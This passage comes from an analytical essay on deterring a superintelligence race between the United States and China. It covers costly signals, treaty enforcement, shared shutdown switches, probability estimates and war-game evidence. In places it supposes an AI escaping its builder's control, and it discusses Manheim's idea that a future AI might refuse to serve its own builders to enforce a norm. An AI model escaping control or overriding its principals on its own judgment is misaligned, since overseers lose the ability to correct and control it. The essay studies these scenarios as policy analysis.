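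Holding back can also be worth more than zero. If a state received benefits worth 20 for complying, such as access to foreign chips, and lost them by racing, the C needed to deter it would fall from about 79 to 43. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that holds back also benefits from facing a slower rival, because mutual deterrence slows both sides.

The rival also needs a reason not to attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that reassurance cannot be separated from deterrence, because a government deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace it expects. Desperation can drive a state into a disastrous war, as it did Japan in 1941, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. Root models what happens when restraint earns nothing. In the simplest version, cooperation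 would bring the United States and China the highest growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### A promise not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals who expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample even when it would be easy. Under restraint, the United States could still build the system. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. Patell and Guest present restraint as self-interest, since a preventive war would greatly harm the United States even if it won.

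Their game has three moves:

1. The builder knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival knows only the odds. The builder sends a signal by accepting some cost.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If it does, both sides lose c and the game ends.
3. If there is no conflict, the builder gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

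An aggressive builder gains V<sub>D</sub> from using the advantage, while a restrained one gains nothing from using it. If either type uses it, the rival loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than it would lose in a conflict. If the builder doesn't use the advantage, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal. To match the running example, let V<sub>D</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> be 100 and c be 30.

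Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the builder pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

| Signal | When the builder pays | Example | Can it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would damage its reputation if broken | Yes, if the penalty is at least V<sub>D</sub> |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a visible gesture | No |
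| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a long-term program | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least V<sub>D</sub> |

Sunk costs fail as signals because an aggressive builder has more to gain from being believed. A restrained builder would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid a conflict, while an aggressive one would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the same conflict and then win 100. An aggressive builder would therefore copy any gesture that a restrained builder was willing to make. Installment costs have the same weakness, since the builder bears them whether or not it tramples anyone.

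Tying hands instead changes what the builder will want to do later. If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 80, an aggressive builder would make the promise, wait for its advantage and then break its word for a net gain of 20. With a penalty of 100, it would gain nothing by doing so. Both kinds of builder then make the same promise, so the rival learns nothing about the builder's intentions, but it doesn't need to because both kinds keep their word. A deposit of 100 has the same effect.

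The appendices also describe a case in which the signal does reveal intentions. An aggressive builder might prefer an early war to the risk of losing an unused advantage as its rival caught up. If it did, and the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 130, only a restrained builder would make the promise. Sunk and installment costs would not reveal intentions even in this case, because a cost high enough to deter the aggressive builder would also deter the restrained one.

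### Why a stronger state might break its word

A penalty of 100 is subject to the power shift problem, because it must still hurt a state that has become far more powerful. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need to deal with them. The penalty could also prove too small. If dominance turned out to be worth 1,000, a penalty of 100 would offset only a tenth of the gain.

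Intentions can change too, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. An election may bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Let p be the chance that a restrained builder turns aggressive before it gains the advantage. The rival expects to lose p × V<sub>B</sub> by waiting and c by fighting, so it waits only if:

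**p ≤ c / V<sub>B</sub>**

With the numbers above, a rival that saw more than a 30 percent chance of such a change would fight, even if it fully trusted the present government. Patell and Guest present this as a way for tied hands to fail, but in their model a penalty of at least V<sub>D</sub> also restrains an aggressive builder, so a change in intentions alone should make no difference. The change matters if the penalty is too small, or if the new leaders value dominance more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

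Racing also makes it harder for a state to convince others that it is harmless, but slowing down might not improve its reputation much. Mueller notes that foreign governments believe actions over words, and that they tend to focus on whatever fits their existing suspicions.

### Promises that could survive a shift in power

Patell and Guest first suggest measures that the United States could begin soon. It could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write that principle into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and end the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members. The wording would need care, because one earlier war-powers bill covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a sudden attack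 with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition.

Each of these measures is weak alone, but Patell and Guest hope that several together would be enough. Some could backfire. If Washington announced special rules for AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were close.

Their more speculative measures try to keep the penalty large. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it used its power against a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. As its economy grew, it could place more chips abroad so that the penalty kept pace with what it could gain from aggression. This comes close to MAIM with consent, since the United States would give another country the power to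 disable part of its AI industry.

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, its AI systems might be unable to design decisive weapons, or might reliably refuse to, though nobody yet knows how to make refusal reliable. Rivals would have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems existed. They would also have to worry that someone could later turn ordinary research into a weapon, or that a limited system might help build a successor without those limits.

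Other proposals build the limits into weapons and infrastructure. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked. "Automatic degradation" would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide, for instance by cutting the power to military datacenters. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint about a serious violation would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an enemy that could fool the sensors might disable American defenses before attacking. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they are not sure that it should.

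### How much assurance is enough

Their case for restraint is much stronger if the rival is unsure what will happen. Their formal model assumes that the builder will certainly gain a decisive advantage unless the rival fights, and that fighting always prevents it. In the sabotage game, where an attack can fail, the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 43 percent (30 divided by 70).

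Domination requires three things. A decisive advantage has to be possible, the builder has to get it, and the builder has to use it against the rival. If the rival puts each of these at 70 percent, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is:

**0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34**

The rival waits, although it considers every step more likely than not. If it put each step at 80 percent, the combined probability would be 51 percent and it would attack. The builder could prevent the attack by lowering the rival's estimate of the last step from 80 percent to below 67 percent. Assurance therefore need not be complete, and several imperfect measures might be enough. The assurance might also need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up.

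A rival that was certain of the first two steps would be harder to reassure, because it would have to put the chance of the third below 43 percent. The stakes matter even more. If the rival stood to lose 300 from being dominated, it would attack at any chance of domination above 14 percent, so the 34 percent estimate that reassured it before would now lead to war.

Reassurance about intentions also doesn't reduce the danger from an AI that escapes its builder's control. A rival that puts the first two steps at 80 percent each and the third at 60 percent sees a 38 percent chance of domination and waits. If it also sees a 20 percent chance that the builder's system would escape and harm it just as badly, the combined danger is 43.5 percent, slightly above the threshold. The rival would then attack, even though it believed the builder's promises as much as before.

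A reassured rival can no longer credibly threaten to sabotage the project, so the builder can race without fearing sabotage. Restraint in Patell and Guest's sense is therefore an alternative to MAIM. It could prevent a war over superintelligence while allowing the race to continue, which anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI would see as a serious drawback. Patell and Guest also consider only American promises, leaving open how China might make similar ones or what the two countries could promise jointly.

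### Living with the race

Other strategies ask for different kinds of restraint, or for none.

| Strategy | What it demands of a state | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint (Patell and Guest) | Limits that still bind it after it gains an advantage | The limits prove too weak, or its leaders change |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | A promise not to attack, plus resilience and steady investment in AI | Progress is sudden, and the promise does not hold |
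| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | Spending on resilience and military countermeasures | The race continues, and rivals misread the preparations |
| Enforced agreement (Hendrycks and Khoja) | Inspections, limits on AI and exposure to penalties | A state cheats, or nobody dares to punish it |

Mazarr's strategy depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", earlier in some fields than in others, with long delays while people test discoveries and build factories. No single moment would then justify an attack, because none would let one country dominate the rest. Mazarr worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist who designs a pathogen with AI or a system that causes harm on its own. Sabotaging another country's datacenters would do little about most of these.

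Mazarr therefore combines mutual promises not to attack with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing for disasters throughout society. Part of the aim is to recreate the assured retaliation that he thinks kept the peace in the Cold War.

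In the sabotage game, if resilience cut an attack's success rate from 70 to 40 percent, the rival's threshold for attacking would rise from 43 to 75 percent. That makes a promise of peace easier to keep, because the rival has less to gain by breaking it. But under the strategy, the United States would also conceal its own AI facilities while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries hid their work successfully, neither would have the knowledge that is supposed to keep them calm. Mazarr accepts that a sudden threshold in AI development could change the situation, and that leaders might act just because they expected one.

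Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout depends less on such a forecast. It aims to get the United States through the transition safely whatever course AI takes, and to keep its later options open, without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would build resilience and develop ways to counter its rivals' new military uses of AI. Both measures have the advantage of not requiring anyone else's agreement.

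Countermeasures reduce what a state could lose if its rival won. Sabotage becomes worthwhile when that loss reaches 43, so a state that lowered it from 100 to 40 would have no reason to attack. Mueller also argues in an earlier chapter that most ways of protecting AI facilities give a country little power to attack others, so they should frighten its rivals less than new weapons would. But private companies own most of the American facilities and may resist paying for protection they don't think they need.

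Mueller also warns that a state cannot fully protect its AI industry and also reassure others by leaving it vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors favor vulnerability, while Mazarr favors protection, which the Rideout strategy also calls for. If AI progress is slow and rivals stay close, protection looks better, because it reduces the reward for attacking and nobody is about to win. If recursion is fast, protection could be worse, because it would shelter the project that everyone had most reason to stop.

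### Threats behind an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". In their account, each state would prefer some visibility into the other's project and some control over it to an unrestricted race that both treat as a national emergency. Once the threat of sabotage had led to inspections, the states would have an agreement with real enforcement, which wary rivals are more likely to trust than a voluntary halt.

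*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict research on frontier AI and check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, the members would use enforcement measures agreed in advance. The coalition would begin with transparency and build up to the full rules in stages, as past arms control agreements have done.

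Hendrycks and Khoja would still call their version MAIM, because they include verification and enforcement in MAIM's more stable forms, but "a treaty with penalties" seems more accurate. Under basic MAIM, each state decides for itself when a project has become intolerable, and it owes nothing to a state that holds back. Under a treaty, the parties agree on which act is forbidden and what evidence proves it, and they promise not to attack anyone who complies. Sabotage becomes one of several penalties, alongside sanctions or a ban on chip sales. As in basic MAIM, no higher authority enforces the rules, so the parties must be willing to impose the penalties themselves.

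The distinction matters because much of the proposal's added stability would come from the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how states could follow an initial warning with a slower but more reliable check, such as sending inspectors or reading computer logs. Suppose a second check dismissed 90 percent of false alarms and confirmed 95 percent of real ones. The false-alarm rate would fall from 10 to 1 percent, while the chance of detecting a race would fall only from 80 to 76 percent. With C at 100, the threat would still deter, provided the inspectors finished before the project did. An agreement could also lower K, since other countries would object less to an attack on a proven violator.

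Reaching such an agreement may require one side to move first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the United States could halt its own development and use its lead to negotiate. It describes the halt as a costly signal that the United States takes the dangers seriously. A halt could reveal more than the sunk costs in Patell and Guest's game, because an aggressive builder can spend money without reducing the prize it hopes to win, while a real halt delays that prize and may let others catch up. The signal would be convincing only if outsiders could verify the halt, and even then an aggressive government might pause briefly and resume.

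Even with an agreement in place, the reward for breaking it would be enormous. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public norm that violators should lose more than they gain, and suggests that the future AI itself might enforce it. A superintelligence that understood the norm and shared broadly human values could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it. This addresses the power shift problem, because the enforcer would become stronger along with the violator. But a government willing to break a treaty would also try to train its AI to obey orders regardless of the norm. Manheim replies that such a system would be too untrustworthy to serve even its creators, and claims only that the norm would shift incentives a little.

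### Giving more states a say

A multi-state version of MAIM could put most advanced chips in a few shared datacenters and give every member a way to switch them off. Pressing a switch that everyone had accepted in advance would be much less likely to start a war than a cyberattack or a missile strike. With K close to zero, members would also have less reason to wait for someone else to act.

Much would depend on how many members had to agree to use the switch. Suppose there are five members, each with a 60 percent chance of noticing a violation and a 2 percent chance of mistaking innocent work for one, and that their errors are independent. If any member could stop the work alone, the group would catch 99 percent of violations but would also wrongly stop innocent work about 10 percent of the time. If two had to agree, the group would still catch 91 percent, and wrongful stops would fall to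 0.4 percent. The two-member rule looks much better, but it would give less assurance to a country that expected the other four to side against it.

Smaller states might gain the most, since they could help stop a dangerous project that they could never sabotage alone. The leading states would give up more, and would want assurance that the others could not use the switch to extract unrelated concessions. The switch would not affect a secret project outside the shared datacenters, so members would still need good intelligence and a believable threat of sabotage to stop one.

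## Probability estimates and war games

The numbers in the sabotage game are arbitrary, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely deterrence is. In December 2025, Delaney, who wrote the critique of MAIM with Wildeford, estimated about a 25 percent chance that the threat or use of sabotage will slow American AI development by at least six months. Other researchers have studied how likely a war over AI is, or have watched people play the two governments in simulated crises.

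### Three premises and their product

In Delaney's version of the argument, with the United States ahead and China as the saboteur, each premise has a probability that takes the earlier ones as given:

1. China expects that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would be almost totally disempowered, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power (70 percent).
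2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25**

The same figures also give probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
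| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, not derived from data or a model, and reasonable people could easily differ from them by 15 percentage points. The next table shows how the 25 percent estimate would change.

| Premise changed | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
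|---|---|---|
| China expects to be disempowered | 20% | 31% |
| China causes the delay | 19% | 32% |
| The United States backs down | 19% | 32% |
| All three | 11% | 48% |

Changing one premise changes the estimate modestly, but changing all three takes it from about one in nine to almost one in two. But the premises may not all move in the same direction. If both governments became convinced that superintelligence would be decisive, China would be more likely to attack, while the United States would be less willing to give up the technology. Raising the first two figures by 15 points and lowering the third by 15 gives 29 percent, close to the original estimate.

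The first premise is a forecast about Chinese opinion. Mazarr found that most Chinese experts did not see a moment of defeat approaching, and Delaney estimates 70 percent, expecting China's awareness to grow as AI advances. If awareness did not grow and the figure were only 30 percent, the product would fall to 11 percent.

### Are the premises independent?

Delaney treats the premises as largely independent and multiplies their probabilities, but also notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Multiplying would still be correct if each probability were estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. The third probability would then be the chance that the United States backs down once China has attacked, which may differ from the chance that it would back down in general.

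Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, and China can partly predict whether it will. China attacks 80 percent of the time if the United States would back down and 30 percent of the time if it would not. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall, but the United States now backs down after 80 percent of the attacks, which raises the final estimate from 25 to 34 percent. If China could predict the American response perfectly and attacked only when the United States would back down, the estimate would be 42 percent.

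The truth of one premise could also make another less likely. A war over Taiwan would make China more willing to attack AI projects and would probably make the United States less willing to back down. In the most extreme case, the estimate would fall to 14 percent. How the premises are connected therefore matters about as much as a 15-point error in each of them.

### What the 25 percent covers

The second premise already includes the six-month delay, so on Delaney's figures the chance that Chinese attacks cause such a delay is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), whatever the United States does next. The 25 percent is the chance that the attacks cause a delay and the United States then backs down.

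Taken literally, the premises also leave out the case in which deterrence works best. When C is 100 in the basic sabotage game, the builder never races, so the rival never has to attack. Delaney recognizes that the United States might decide not to race, at least visibly, if it expected China to attack and itself to back down. But the second premise would then be false, because it requires attacks that cause a delay. Including restraint without an attack would raise the estimate, as would including Russia, which Delaney leaves out for simplicity.

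A six-month delay would also be too short to justify sabotage in the earlier example, where the danger had a 40 percent chance of passing in each year of delay, either because the rival caught up or because the two governments reached an agreement. Six months would give it only about a 23 percent chance. With L at 100 and K at 30, the rival would lose more by causing the delay than it could expect to save.

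Delaney gives no probability that the standoff, once begun, would last. Building superintelligence slowly and safely might take years or decades, and a government that could not confirm its rivals' compliance would be tempted to break out first. If the standoff had a 25 percent chance of beginning and then a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it began and lasted five years would be about 15 percent, and the chance that it began and lasted ten years would be about 9 percent. Better verification would improve these odds if it were in place early enough to prevent the first breakout.

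### Would governments go to war over AI?

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak, 2025) at the low end.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give a similar answer in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examine how developing AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, would affect relations between states, and leave aside whether it is technically close. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting, apply them to three scenarios, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its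 own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Both findings remain in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

The low probability of war can be reconciled with Delaney's estimate. Delaney puts the chance of the dangerous outcome, in which China causes a delay and the United States does not back down, at 17 percent. The United States might then repair its datacenters and carry on, or respond with a cyberattack of its own. If a quarter of these cases led to war, the overall chance of war by this route would be about 4 percent, which many people would call low.

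A low chance of war is therefore poor evidence that MAIM would work, because war would be rare both if the threat of sabotage stopped every race and if governments ignored superintelligence and let the leader win.

The finding about monopolies is a bigger problem for MAIM because it describes a leader attacking a follower, whereas MAIM relies on the follower attacking the leader. The sabotage game suggests one reason the leader might be more willing to attack. If its AI made retaliation less dangerous and cut K from 30 to 10, an attack with a 70 percent chance of success would be worthwhile to avoid any loss above 14. The follower, with K still at 30, would need to fear a loss of at least 43. The leader's attack would come after the race, too late for MAIM to prevent the monopoly. The prospect of such an attack would also make holding back less attractive, since a state that let its rival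 win might later be attacked for trying to catch up.

The danger also depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining the importance of advanced AI could make a preventive attack more likely.

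Supporters of MAIM face the same dilemma. One policy Delaney lists for people who prefer MAIM to an American race is to make China more aware of the risks of racing. If this raised the probability of the first premise from 70 to 85 percent, the chance of an attack followed by the United States backing down would rise from 25 to 31 percent, but the chance of an attack followed by the United States not backing down would also rise, from 17 to 20 percent. Persuading China of the danger without also preparing the United States to accept a slowdown would therefore increase both the benefit and the risk.

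### Sabotage in tabletop games

In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of governments or companies and decide how to respond as a crisis develops. In MIRI's critique, David Abecassis reports that in two such games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued. He had not yet seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

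This resembles the outcome of the basic sabotage game when C is 10, in which the builder races and the rival attacks whatever it detects. Abecassis calls the pattern stable, since both sides continue their projects despite the attacks. For the same reason it is not deterrence, but it gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage could slow a determined state.

Root's mathematical models suggest why neither side might give up. The later versions add repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and each strengthens the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. The threat of punishment is weaker when one victory could end the contest, because the winner would have little to fear from later rounds.

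Abecassis acknowledges that he has seen only a limited number of games. If he had seen ten, for example, and sabotage had never stopped a project, the true success rate of sabotage in such games could still be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, all ten games would pass without a stopped project about 5 percent of the time. With 300 games and the same result, the upper limit would be about 1 percent.

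Running more war games would not correct a mistake in their rules. If the organizers adopt the earlier assumption that an attack every six months destroys three months' work, a project will slow down in every game but never stop. That result would reflect the organizers' view of sabotage, which could be wrong. Evidence about real datacenters, saved models and chip supplies is a better guide to how much damage an attack would do.

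The players' choices are more informative, but a player who starts a war loses nothing outside the game. In the earlier example with retaliation, a rival that would lose 1,000 in a war attacks only if the chance of war is 6 percent or less. A player who felt only a tenth of that loss would attack even at 60 percent. Games may therefore make governments look more willing to sabotage each other than they are. They may also make the threat of escalation look too weak to deter a race, because the player running the AI project also loses nothing outside the game if war breaks out.

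In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, players typically form four teams that represent governments and other important participants in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system when they thought they were falling behind. The game's developers said that this concern had been rising over time. These attacks are much closer to MAIM than the monopoly-preserving attacks that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, but "sometimes" is too vague to compare with Delaney's 60 percent.

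Axios also describes technology firms that emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. This matters for the third premise because Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker, while acknowledging that private companies make many of the important choices. A president might agree to slow down under pressure from China, but a company might continue the forbidden research without telling the government. China could then mistake the company's deception for an American decision to race, and attack again.

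### Practicing for a crisis

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the exercises begin with a scenario that combines an acute crisis for American national or economic security with a sign of where AI is heading. A person playing the National Security Advisor then leads a discussion of what the crisis means.

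This format suits the purpose Predd and colleagues describe, which is to learn how the United States should prepare. It could reveal, for instance, that officials had no plan for telling sabotage from an accident, or that two departments each expected the other to protect a datacenter. But because the organizers choose the crisis, even hundreds of exercises could not show how often China would sabotage an American project.

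Games in which both sides make their own choices can reveal misunderstandings that nobody wrote into the rules. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize between American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. One simulation cannot show how common such mistakes are, but it does show that a signal that seems clear to the sender can be read as nearly the opposite of what was meant.

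The escalation ladder depends on signals of this kind. Suppose that sabotage carries a 2 percent chance of war through deliberate retaliation. If the builder also mistook one attack in ten for the start of a general war, and half of those mistakes led to war, the total chance would be about 7 percent, above the 6 percent that the rival would accept in the earlier example. But a rival that believed its signal was clear would count only the 2 percent and attack.
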